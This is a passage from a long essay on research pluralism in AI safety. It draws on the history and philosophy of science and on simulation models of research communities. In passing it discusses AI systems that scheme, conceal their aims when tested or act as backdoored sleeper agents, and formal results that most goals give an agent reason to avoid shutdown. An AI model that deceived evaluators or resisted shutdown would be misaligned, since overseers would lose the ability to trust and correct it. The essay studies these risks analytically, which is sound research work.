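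Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to the ML framework and protected their early ideas from it. He accepts that ML researchers pushed alignment researchers to be more precise and to learn from existing literature. But he thinks real progress comes from developing a new framework until it can replace the old one.

### Objections from his readers

Ngo thinks much of AI safety is now where ML was ten years ago, with familiar concepts too vague to support clear thought. His examples include "scheming", "AGI timelines", the distinction between misuse and misalignment, and "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. He has a good case on P(doom), since AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute counted different disasters and got very different numbers. The distinction between misuse and misalignment also breaks down if an employee secretly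 trains a system to serve him and it then deceives everybody else. But a concept with awkward edge cases can still be useful, and some researchers defend timelines and the probability of an AI takeover on that ground.

He applies this criticism most strongly to the part of the field connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He says this part includes most safety teams at AI companies and has most of the money and jobs, but that people outside it produce nearly all the important new concepts. One group of outsiders studies models in terms of personas, which are characters that a model learns to imitate from its training text. Later training selects among these characters.

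Bronson Schoen, who commented on the essay, thought this division was too neat. He believed Anthropic's researchers were trying to make the persona idea understandable to less convinced companies and to find out where it stops working, rather than just adopting it from outsiders. He doubted that different frameworks explained the friction between company researchers and their critics, and he worried that talk of rival groups would polarise people. Ngo claims that researchers treat scheming as a yes-or-no property, but Schoen had not seen them do so. He also didn't want experiments to wait for a definition of "alignment".

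Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, doubted that the persona work had produced anything of value and said its claims looked unfalsifiable. He thought ordinary safety work at AI companies did more good, because the alignment of current models will matter directly if AI soon begins to improve itself. A reader replied that the persona idea had probably guided some of Evans's later experiments, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave much more widely. This would answer Gao only if people who think in terms of personas had predicted the wider misbehaviour, rather than explaining it afterwards.

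Two other readers described working in a separate framework. One was trying to build one, but could not tell whether he was succeeding and didn't expect other people to be able to tell either. The other wanted to apply research on how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, but had found almost no audience because hardly anyone had both the technical training and a familiarity with the concepts. Isolation had protected their ideas from premature criticism, but it had also kept the two readers from getting help.

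### Kuhn and the limits of translation

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, popularized the idea that scientists can fail to understand one another in this way. He argued that scientists normally work within one paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, until it accumulates problems it can't solve and a new paradigm replaces it. He called successive paradigms incommensurable because no neutral language exists for comparing them point by point. For instance, Newton and Einstein both wrote about mass, but mass can be converted into energy only in Einstein's physics.

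Kuhn later distinguished translating a language from learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn spoke of "dephlogisticated air". A modern reader can often tell that they meant oxygen, but if she replaces their term with "oxygen", she loses its connection to the rest of their theory. She can still learn to use their terms as they did. Failed translations therefore don't show that researchers must work apart, because some researchers can become fluent in both frameworks.

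Kuhn wanted most scientists to concentrate on one paradigm, since detailed work within it would eventually expose its faults. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that some faults can be seen only from outside it. Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, describes Feyerabend's example of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Feyerabend claimed that scientists working only with the older thermodynamics, which didn't mention molecules, would not have recognised this motion as a problem for their theory. Scientists who thought of heat as molecular motion made predictions that experimenters could test. Historians could dispute the details, as Chang says, but situational awareness in AI fits the same pattern. Few people would have designed a test of whether a model can tell it is being evaluated without a framework that allows for models having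 such knowledge.

### Two puzzles about water

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, bases his case for pluralism on chemistry. By 1800 most chemists had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's view that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. That year William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle put two wires from Alessandro Volta's new battery into water. Granados Mateo explains in *Is Water H₂O? (2)* that hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, nearly two inches away. If electricity was splitting particles of water, both gases should have come from the same place.

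Johann Wilhelm Ritter proposed that electricity combined with water rather than splitting it. Water and negative electricity made hydrogen at the negative wire, and water and positive electricity made oxygen at the positive wire. Each gas formed where it appeared, which explained why the two gases appeared at separate wires. But on this account water was an element after all, and hydrogen and oxygen were compounds.

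Chemists who held that water was a compound needed another explanation for the distance between the two gases. Some supposed that one gas travelled invisibly through the liquid, and others imagined a chain of water particles between the wires. When the negative wire took hydrogen from the nearest particle, the oxygen left behind combined with hydrogen from the next particle, and this repeated along the chain until oxygen was released at the far end. Neither account explained everything. Meanwhile, experimenters tried different metals and solutions, and Humphry Davy put the wires in separate cups joined only by wet asbestos. Michael Faraday found the quantitative laws of electrolysis in the 1830s. Half a century later, Svante Arrhenius proposed that dissolved substances split into charged particles, or ions. His theory combined ideas from three rival systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius had contributed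 charged particles, Faraday had weakened the assumption that static attraction explained everything, and Rudolf Clausius had suggested that molecules sometimes split without a current.

The other puzzle was water's formula. Chemists could measure that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen, but they couldn't count atoms. If water has n hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs 8n times as much as a hydrogen atom, which is 8 times as much for HO and 16 times as much for H₂O. Chemists needed the formula to find the atomic weights and the atomic weights to find the formula, so they couldn't rule out either formula by weighing water alone.

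*Is Water H₂O?* (Chang, 2011) describes how long chemists took to break the circle. In 1808 John Dalton chose HO. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had found that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen. Amedeo Avogadro soon combined this result with the assumption that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, and concluded that water was H₂O. Most chemists rejected this at first because it implied that particles of hydrogen and oxygen gas were pairs of identical atoms, and many saw no reason for identical atoms to stick together. Consensus took another half century and insights from organic chemistry. Chemists came to see alcohol as water with one hydrogen replaced by a group of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and ether as water with two replaced. Water therefore had to contain two replaceable hydrogens. The formulas based on replacing parts of molecules now agreed with those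 based on gas volumes, and this agreement was strong evidence because the two methods rested on different assumptions.

Philosophers can question how much these cases prove. Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, accepts its main argument but finds its separation of atomic chemistry into five distinct systems exaggerated. Chang also claims that chemists gave up phlogiston too quickly and later had to use concepts such as the electron to reinvent some of what it offered. This may be right, but nobody can test how nineteenth-century chemistry would have developed if chemists had kept phlogiston.

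The two puzzles also support different kinds of pluralism. Most chemists dropped Ritter's theory early, although electrolysis had not refuted it, and the field still solved the distance problem. The rival explanations that contributed to the solution mostly assumed that water was a compound, so this case supports having many explanations within one framework. The history of water's formula is better evidence for keeping incompatible frameworks, because chemists using different systems meant different things by atomic weight, and each system yielded facts that the others could not easily provide.

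Chang recommends two kinds of pluralism. Under "tolerant" pluralism, each school works in its own way, even if it is sure the others are wrong, provided no school suppresses another. Under "interactive" pluralism, which he prefers, the schools also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine. Einstein's special relativity, for instance, came out of a conflict between mechanics and electrodynamics. Ngo's protected frameworks would fit under tolerant pluralism. But Ngo wants the new framework to replace the old one eventually, whereas Chang would keep the old one too if it were still useful, as classical mechanics is for calculating the orbits of planets.

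### When several frameworks are worth the cost

Adam Shimi, who uses Chang's cases, wanted a test for when each of his four levels of pluralism is useful. He compares evidence to ore buried in a landscape. If evidence is thinly scattered, a single researcher needs many methods. For example, archaeologists reconstructed a Maya sacrifice by combining the state of the burned bones, chemical traces of where the victims grew up, colonial documents, oral traditions, buildings and images. If there is more than one good place to look for evidence, the community should try several approaches. If several ways of stating the problem are reasonably productive, it should keep them all, even if one is much better than the others.

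Shimi's test is strictest when researchers work on different problems, a kind of plurality he already distrusts. Work on a different problem helps only if the findings tell researchers something about the original one, and Shimi could not think of a clear historical example where they had. By his test, research on stopping a company's leaders from giving an AI secret loyalties would be worthwhile even to someone who cares only about AI takeover, since a method that reveals a hidden loyalty may also reveal a hidden goal. Research on breaking up monopolies would be harder to justify to that person. But the test doesn't determine which problem the community should start with, and someone with the structural model would start with concentrated power.

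Applying the test also requires knowing where the evidence is before anyone has looked for it. Shimi cites historical linguists, who have reconstructed much of the ancestor of most European languages using a single method. They discovered that one method was enough by succeeding with it. In AI safety, the ML framework led to better systems and the older alignment framework anticipated how some of them would behave, so both seem productive enough to keep. Gao and Ngo would disagree about whether the persona framework passes the test.

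Shimi deliberately ignores psychology, social structure and limited resources in order to find the ideal strategy first. Ngo's argument is largely about those factors. He thinks new frameworks fail to develop because jobs and reputations depend on the dominant one, and a community can have this problem even when the evidence is distributed in the way that favours pluralism.

### Working together without a shared framework

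In *Trading Zone*, the historian Peter Galison rejects Kuhn's picture of separate frameworks that don't engage with one another. He observed that twentieth-century physics contained at least three communities: instrument builders, experimenters and theorists. They had their own journals and conferences, and often disagreed about what exists and how to prove it. But their views and methods rarely all changed at once. When theorists adopted a new theory, experimenters might go on using the same detectors in the same way. This continuity held physics together, and Galison thinks science is strong because it isn't unified.

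These communities cooperated in what Galison calls trading zones. Anthropologists have found that two peoples can agree on rules for exchanging goods even if they disagree about the meaning of the goods or of the exchange itself. They may start with a few words for particular purposes, then develop a simplified language called a pidgin, and eventually a creole, which is rich enough for poetry. Galison's main case is the American laboratory that developed radar during the Second World War, where theoretical physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields and radio engineers in terms of circuits. They worked out a way of calculating that belonged to neither group, and by the end of the war it had grown into a new field, microwave physics. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* uses the same case to argue that any large project spanning several disciplines has to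 create such a language.

AI safety has the beginnings of a shared language between frameworks in its research on whether models notice that they are being tested. When a model does notice, a researcher who worries about AI takeover may see a system concealing its aims, while an engineer may see test examples that don't resemble real ones. They can still agree to count how often the model mentions being tested and to measure how its behaviour changes when researchers suppress its internal signs of noticing. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* reached a similar agreement on policy in a joint text, where each side could support independent audits for its own reasons.

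Trading still needs some common ground. The physicists and engineers had the same enemy, worked in the same building and could see whether the radar found the aeroplane. AI researchers can study the same current model, but not a superintelligent system that nobody has built. A simplified language may also leave out the ideas that matter most. The engineer and the person with the takeover model can agree on their measurements without discussing whether "correct generalization" means anything. If one side controls most of the money and jobs, the shared vocabulary may also come mostly from that side, as Ngo fears.

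In *Conceptual Rounding Errors* (2025), Jan Kulveit says that people who hear a new idea often round it to the nearest one they already know and conclude that nothing new has been said. This happens easily between groups that share some vocabulary, because people may not notice that a familiar word has a different meaning. Another researcher, Sahil, hopes that AI will make fixed common formalisms less necessary by adapting ideas to each group's context as needed, an approach he calls "live theory". This might spare researchers from having to express every idea in one set of terms, but an AI translator could make rounding errors too, and people who know only one framework would struggle to notice them.

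### Disagreeing about what counts as evidence

Frameworks also differ in the kinds of evidence their users accept. Shimi compares alignment to curing a disease that has not yet appeared. Nobody can collect data on patients or test drugs, so the usual methods of science and engineering lose many of their guarantees. Researchers on both sides sometimes judge work by its type of evidence without examining the claim. Shimi noticed that some ML researchers assume any experiment is relevant to alignment, while others dismiss an argument as strange without asking what it is meant to show. He also noticed the opposite mistake among some alignment researchers, who reject experiments just because they use current systems.

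His remedy is to make the form of each argument explicit, and his best example comes from theoretical computer science. Many alignment researchers argue that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between B, C and D. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. A comes first in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent prefers to stay on. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. They showed that, under certain conditions, if you rearrange which outcomes a goal rewards, most of the resulting goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

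Shimi uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as scheduling, to answer the objection that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling outcomes at random. The algorithm is fast in practice, although it has been proven to take an enormous time on the worst problems. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by showing that the bad cases are so rare and fragile that slight random changes usually remove them. Turner's theorems similarly suggest that goals that give an AI no reason to stay on are rare and easy to miss, but they don't give the probability that a real AI will have such a goal.

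Once the argument is in this form, a critic can make specific objections instead of just calling it speculative. She can argue that developers deliberately aim for the rare safe goals, or that the goals people actually choose come from a small region where safe goals are common. ML researchers could investigate either possibility by experiment. This translation works better than "goal misgeneralization" because it preserves the original claim and lets both sides see how that claim could be wrong.

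Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, made a broader case for combining the two kinds of evidence in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from 2022. In what he calls the engineering approach, researchers study existing systems, while in the philosophy approach they use thought experiments about very capable ones. Steinhardt thought each side undervalued the other. Engineers can't simply extend current trends, because systems can change qualitatively as they grow. Language models, for example, began to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. But many findings still hold after such changes. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image could fool a neural network, and much larger networks still have this weakness. Thought experiments can suggest what might go wrong in future systems, and experiments can show which details the philosophers have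 missed.

*Sleeper Agents* followed this pattern by turning a system that philosophers had only imagined into a model that both sides could study. Steinhardt's approach will probably work less well for claims that apply only to systems far more advanced than today's, because researchers cannot build an example to study.

Some disputes remain even when both sides accept the same data. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many of these disputes to two views of intelligence. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many kinds, each tied to an environment. When larger models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence and pluralists see improvement on those particular tests. Realists also tend to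 treat superintelligence as the main danger and to look for one general solution, whereas pluralists expect different dangers in different settings.

Realists and pluralists disagree even about when two systems are solving the same problem. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same navigation problem by different methods. A pluralist says that only an outside observer would call it one problem. Oldenburg and colleagues hope that stating such assumptions will help researchers separate philosophical differences from empirical ones. They also point out that if pluralists apply the word "intelligence" to every successful adaptation, it explains little.

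Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of their AI company offer no standard argument or single text to answer. One reader replied that they were accepting only empirical evidence. Both complaints seem partly fair. An argument can be good without an experiment behind it, but people who want others to act on a conclusion should say clearly what would count against it. Keeping a framework apart is therefore easier to defend while its users are developing ideas than when they are asking governments or companies to act on them.

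### Signs that the timing was wrong

Researchers have probably merged two frameworks too soon if people who know only the translated version make different predictions from people who know the original. To check, some users of a new framework could predict the outcomes of 20 yes-or-no experiments, chosen so that about half the answers are yes. ML researchers who have read only the translation would then say what the framework predicts. If they match on about ten, they are doing no better than chance, and the translation has conveyed very little. Random guessing would produce 15 or more matches only about 2% of the time. This test measures whether the translation preserved the framework's meaning, and running the experiments would show whether the framework is any good.

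A sign that takes longer to appear is that researchers have to reintroduce a distinction the translation removed, as Chang claims happened after chemists gave up phlogiston. It would also be a bad sign if studies using the translated term kept succeeding but the people who raised the original worry saw no reason to worry less. That could mean the studies are about something else, or that nothing would reassure those people, so they should say in advance which result would reassure them.

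A framework has probably been kept apart too long if its users can't point to anything they found or predicted that outsiders had missed. Another sign is that outsiders keep making the same discoveries under other names, so the two groups are duplicating work. A third is that nobody can tell whether the project is succeeding, which is how one of Ngo's readers described his position. Any young framework will show some of these signs, so funders who want to protect one should agree on a date to review it, perhaps three years ahead.

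At that review, they shouldn't ask whether the new framework has replaced the old one. Avogadro's formula would have failed that test for about fifty years. But chemists who worked with gas volumes, electrolysis or weights alone all produced results that their rivals could check and use long before anyone knew whose atomic weights were right.

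## Whether diversity helps a community find the right answer

Nobody can rerun the history of a science to test whether diversity helps, so philosophers and economists build simplified models of research communities, on paper or in computer simulations, and vary how the members choose work and share results. The benefit of diversity in these models depends on conditions that AI safety only partly meets, although people often cite the models as evidence that diversity helps.

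### Prizes and the division of labour

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and they still haven't solved the problem. Someone in charge of the whole group would have moved a few chemists to model-building, where they could improve the group's chance of success more than by adding to the X-ray work.

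Suppose that n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If there are N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k

With 100 researchers, k = 1/50, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives the 60–40 split from the earlier example. Everyone should use the better method only if ln(p₁/p₂) is at least kN.

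Kitcher then asks what selfish scientists would do. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 use the better method, each has about a 0.52% chance of the prize. The first to switch to the other method would have a 0.79% chance, so people keep switching until about 74 use the better method and 26 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 63%, close to the best possible 64% and well above the 52% it would have if everyone used the better method.

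Prizes don't work as well when a method needs many people before it makes progress. Suppose each method starts slowly and reaches its full potential at 40 people. On Kitcher's S-shaped curve, a researcher who switched methods alone would have a 0.07% chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of ten switched together, each member would have a chance of about 0.63%. Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit when laboratory directors who change direction take their staff with them.

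In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this custom, the priority rule, as a way of dividing effort among research programmes to society's benefit. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), object that once you consider how news of a discovery spreads, the rule no longer looks like a way of doing this, and can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

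Kitcher's selfish scientists spread out because the prize is for solving the problem. Such a prize would be hard to award in AI safety, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody may know whose work prevented it, or whether one was ever likely. If researchers are rewarded for publishing instead, they will spread out over whatever is easy to publish, which is roughly Wentworth's complaint about the field.

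### How a community can agree too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper, looks at a different problem. His scientists all want the truth and all reason correctly, but they can share their results so well that they go wrong together. One round of his example works like this:

1. Four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works. A new one may be better or worse, and they give it a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better.
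2. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better. The first two stay with the old one and learn nothing about the new one. The other two try it.
3. The new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Everyone agrees that such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each bad result multiplies the odds in its favour by 2/3.
4. All four hear about both trials, so they all multiply their odds by 4/9. The most optimistic falls from 66% to 46%, and the others fall to 18%, 30% and 32%.
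5. Nobody now prefers the new treatment, so nobody tries it again. No further evidence about it arrives, and the community has lost it for good.

The chance of two bad results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so this outcome is not rare. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, her confidence would still have been about 56% and she would have tried again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a ring, each researcher saw only her two neighbours' results. A wheel added one person connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone saw all the results. The ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest. He also tried every possible network of up to six people. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks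 had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

The sparse networks did better because unlucky results reached fewer people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed treatment in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, she was almost three times as likely to give up in the connected network, because she had already heard so much discouraging news.

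In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubbornness could have the same effect. Suppose two researchers think the new treatment works half the time, but one bases this on the equivalent of four past patients and the other on 7,000. If they both see 540 successes in 1,000 patients, the first raises her estimate to 54% and the second only to 50.5%. When researchers held beliefs as firm as the second one's, the complete network worked best, because nobody gave up too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to agree. But stubborn researchers in sparse networks often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

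Zollman's historical example was the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. According to Zollman, most researchers then dropped the idea for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Later critics point out that nobody has shown from historical evidence that Palmer's study had this influence, or that the bacterial theory was popular before it. The case illustrates how a misleading result could lead researchers to drop a correct idea, but it is weak evidence that this happens in real science.

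### How narrow the conditions are

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different numbers. Zollman had set the old treatment to work 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher treated 1,000 patients a round, so the better treatment would produce one extra success on average, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 16. One researcher would need roughly a million patients before the gap between the treatments was twice the typical chance error.

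If the new treatment worked 51% of the time, ten researchers in a ring had an advantage of less than two percentage points over ten in a complete network. At 52.5%, where data from about 1,600 patients would be equally clear, the advantage disappeared. It also shrank when each researcher collected more data per round or when there were more researchers. With 100 researchers and the original tiny gap between treatments, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the ring would take about 165 years instead of 20 months, for a gain in reliability of less than one percentage point.

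Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network to be more reliable than less connected ones in this kind of simulation, so Zollman was right about the direction of the effect. But they found that his result held only when learning was hard, with few people, little data and similar options. They also think it is odd to hide results when the problem is having too few. A community can instead ask some members to keep testing an unpopular option, or require more data before anyone abandons it. Both measures prevent early agreement while letting everyone use all the evidence.

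Results on other tasks are mixed. Angere and Olsson (2016) review studies from several disciplines in which dense communication harmed groups in a wide range of cases. In an experiment with human volunteers that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. But in simulations where researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, highly connected groups can do better. Zollman (2025) surveys the research and concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

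The idea that transient diversity helps a group has held up better than the idea that sparse communication does. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* proposes that many seemingly different things that help groups solve problems, including force of habit, garbled messages and sparse networks, work by keeping several solutions under consideration until the group agrees. In another recent simulation, people who copied a randomly chosen better solution could end up ahead of people who always copied the best one. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that create diversity do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

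### Searching a landscape

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two options, but real researchers choose among many approaches and can change them gradually. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), represent the approaches to a topic as squares on a map, where a square's height is the scientific importance of what researchers can learn there. Scientists start in different places and look for the hills, but they can see only the squares next to their own. Some ignore what others have done. "Followers" prefer squares that others have explored, and "mavericks" avoid them.

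Weisberg and Muldoon reported that followers did worse than people who ignored one another, while mavericks did far better than either. Adding some mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. These results seem to be a strong argument for encouraging people to work on something new.

Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed it in 2015. They identified errors behind the original conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They also tried more complicated landscapes, where it was doubtful that learning from others helped. Johanna Thoma changed a different assumption, letting scientists learn about distant approaches and move to them without crossing every square in between. A mixture of scientists who explored new ground and scientists who worked near existing discoveries then did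 well, but only if they were flexible enough and knew enough about distant work. A later re-examination concluded that these simulations do not yet make a clear case for cognitive diversity.

The disagreement matters for AI safety because a researcher cannot easily move from interpretability to governance, for example. Thoma's result suggests that a community gets less from its explorers if everybody else is too specialised to follow them. It also suggests that researchers should learn enough about other directions to recognise a good one, even if they spend nearly all their time on their own direction.

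Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known claim for diversity in 2004. In their simulation, solvers search for a high value on a ring of 2,000 positions with random values. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, tried in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. For example, a solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 looks two places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with five and eleven, and continues until none of the three helps. Hong and Page compared a team of the best individual solvers with a team picked at random. Team members took over from one another whenever they got stuck, and on average the random team finished at a higher value.

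This happens because the best solvers tend to use similar step lengths and get stuck in the same places. Suppose a team has reached a value higher than 90% of positions. Any one step then has a 90% chance of leading somewhere worse, so a single solver with three step lengths is stuck with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%. Ten random solvers will have about 11 of the 12 step lengths between them, so they are all stuck with probability 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31%. If ten similar top solvers had only eight step lengths between them, that probability would be 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

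Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same conclusion, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised in 2014. The theorem assumes that whenever a group has not found the best answer, at least one type of solver can improve on what it has. It also draws solvers from a pool so large that it contains many copies of every type. The team of top performers then consists of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. A large enough random team contains every type, so by the first assumption it never gets stuck. Thompson objected that this result is close to trivial and has little bearing on real teams of experts, who are not copies of one person.

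Thompson also argued that the random team did well in the simulation because it was random, not because it was diverse. Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in 2019. In the same year he, Patrick Grim and several colleagues tested less random landscapes and found that the advantage of diversity over ability depended on how random the landscape was. On a completely random landscape, skill at one problem is almost no guide to skill at the next, so expertise hardly exists. If past success in AI research helps people judge new problems, a community should give more weight to ability than Hong and Page's result suggests.

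### What carries over to AI risk

Zollman's trap seems real in AI safety. If everyone leaves a research direction after two disappointing projects, nobody will find out whether the projects were just unlucky. The field is also small and its evidence weak, the conditions under which Rosenstock and colleagues found early agreement to be a danger.

But Zollman's researchers all agree about what each result would mean. Suppose two people start with even odds that a system is safe, and it then passes ten tests. One thinks a safe system is 1.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each test, so her odds rise to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or a 98% chance that the system is safe. The other accepts the takeover model and thinks a deceptive system would be just as likely to pass, so he stays at 50%. Changing how much they communicate won't bring them together. Before they divide up the experiments, they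 need to find a test that both would accept as evidence.

AI safety may also have too much of the lasting kind of diversity. The sceptics and worried researchers who debated in 2023 barely changed their views, and researchers often read and talk mainly to people who share their framework. This combination of firm beliefs and limited communication kept the researchers in Zollman's model from ever agreeing. So Ngo's advice to protect young frameworks is safer if it means protecting people from pressure to give up early, without keeping them from seeing other groups' results.

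Another assumption is that everybody reports honestly. Rosenstock and colleagues describe simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants are biased and only try to persuade the community of their own view. Highly connected networks did better than sparse ones in those simulations. An AI company has a commercial interest in evidence that its products are safe, so this result is a reason for researchers to share their data as widely as they can, even if they would be wise to ignore one another's conclusions for a while.

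The assumption that most affects the case for dividing the work is Kitcher's. He supposes that any answer is recognisably right or wrong when it arrives. In the example of 100 researchers, a 60–40 split gave a 64% chance of success because the community would use whichever answer was correct. Suppose instead that each team is just as likely to produce a plausible-looking method when its model of AI risk is false as when it is true. A developer can use only one method, and chooses the one from direction A whenever there is one. The chance of success becomes

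0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.30 ≈ 49%

which is slightly worse than the 52% from putting everyone on A. The developer might be able to use both methods at once, which would restore the advantage. Otherwise a community that wants to benefit from rival directions has to invest in ways to tell which of them has succeeded. Hong and Page's solvers and Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists never face this difficulty because they can always see how high they are.

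### How much time there is

All these communities can recover from mistakes if they have enough rounds. To see how a deadline changes the advice, take one researcher from Zollman's example. The new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and each trial points the right way 60% of the time. An open-minded researcher starts 66% confident in the new treatment and drops it once bad results outnumber good ones by two. A stubborn one starts 90% confident and drops it when they outnumber good ones by six. Once she drops it, she never returns. These are the chances that each will be using the better treatment at the deadline:

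| Trials before the deadline | Open-minded | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 59% |
| 20 | 75% | 72% |
| 30 | 76% | 81% |
| No deadline | 78% | 96% |

With unlimited time, the open-minded researcher abandons a better treatment 44% of the time and the stubborn one only 9% of the time. But if the new treatment is worse, the open-minded researcher needs ten trials on average to find out, and the stubborn one needs thirty. Lazer and Friedman found a similar reversal in a 2007 simulation of groups working on a complex problem, where efficient communication helped in the short run but hurt in the long run.

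If Shimi's guess of 5 to 15 years is right, a team that finishes two projects a year would complete between 10 and 30, and the better policy changes within that range. Someone who thought 10 and 30 equally likely should be open-minded, which gives a 73% chance of being right, compared with 70% for being stubborn. However, three stubborn researchers who share their results will each see about 30 trials in the time each takes to run ten, and will be right roughly 80% of the time. This supports Rosenstock and colleagues' advice to combine persistence with open data, and suggests that making experiments quicker would help as much as having more years.

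The best split under Kitcher's formula also depends on how much time researchers have. If people with half as much time make half as much progress, k falls from 1/50 to 1/100 and the best split of the 100 researchers moves from 60–40 to 70–30. With a fifth of the time, kN is 0.4, just below ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so everyone should work on the likelier direction, because they would not get far enough there for returns to diminish much.

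Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of two rival theories, exactly one of which is true. If everyone works on the first, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community gives both a proper trial, it gains u₂ when the true theory overcomes its problems, which happens with probability p, and otherwise gains nothing. Dividing is better when

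p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the theories have probabilities of 60% and 40%, u₁ is 100 and u₂ is 60. The community should then divide if p is above one third. If ten years of work would have a 50% chance of confirming a true theory, the community should test both. If it has two years and the chance is only 20%, it should act on the more likely theory now. Kitcher assumes that no false theory overcomes all its problems, which someone with the takeover model would dispute.

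A decisive test that happens only once is harder to include in these simulations, because a researcher who gets a bad result loses one round and can always run another. That assumption is reasonable under the repair model, where keeping a few stubborn teams is a precaution that takes few resources. Under the takeover model, the only useful rounds are those the community completes beforehand on weaker systems, and they are useful only if success on those systems is evidence about the stronger one.

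## Whether the directions add up, fail together or obstruct one another

Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, and each fails 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the figure is

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

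The second safeguard then catches only 35% of the failures that get past the first, instead of 70%.

A shared weakness can produce this correlation. Suppose both safeguards are certain to fail in circumstances that have a 17.6% chance of occurring, and otherwise each fails independently 15% of the time. Each still fails about 30% of the time overall, and both fail together about 19.5% of the time. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could not bring the risk below 17.6%. Replacing the second safeguard with one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the risk to 15% (0.3 × 0.5). The portfolio argument for spreading research therefore depends on whether the resulting methods fail for the same reasons, as well as on how promising each looks by itself.

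### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

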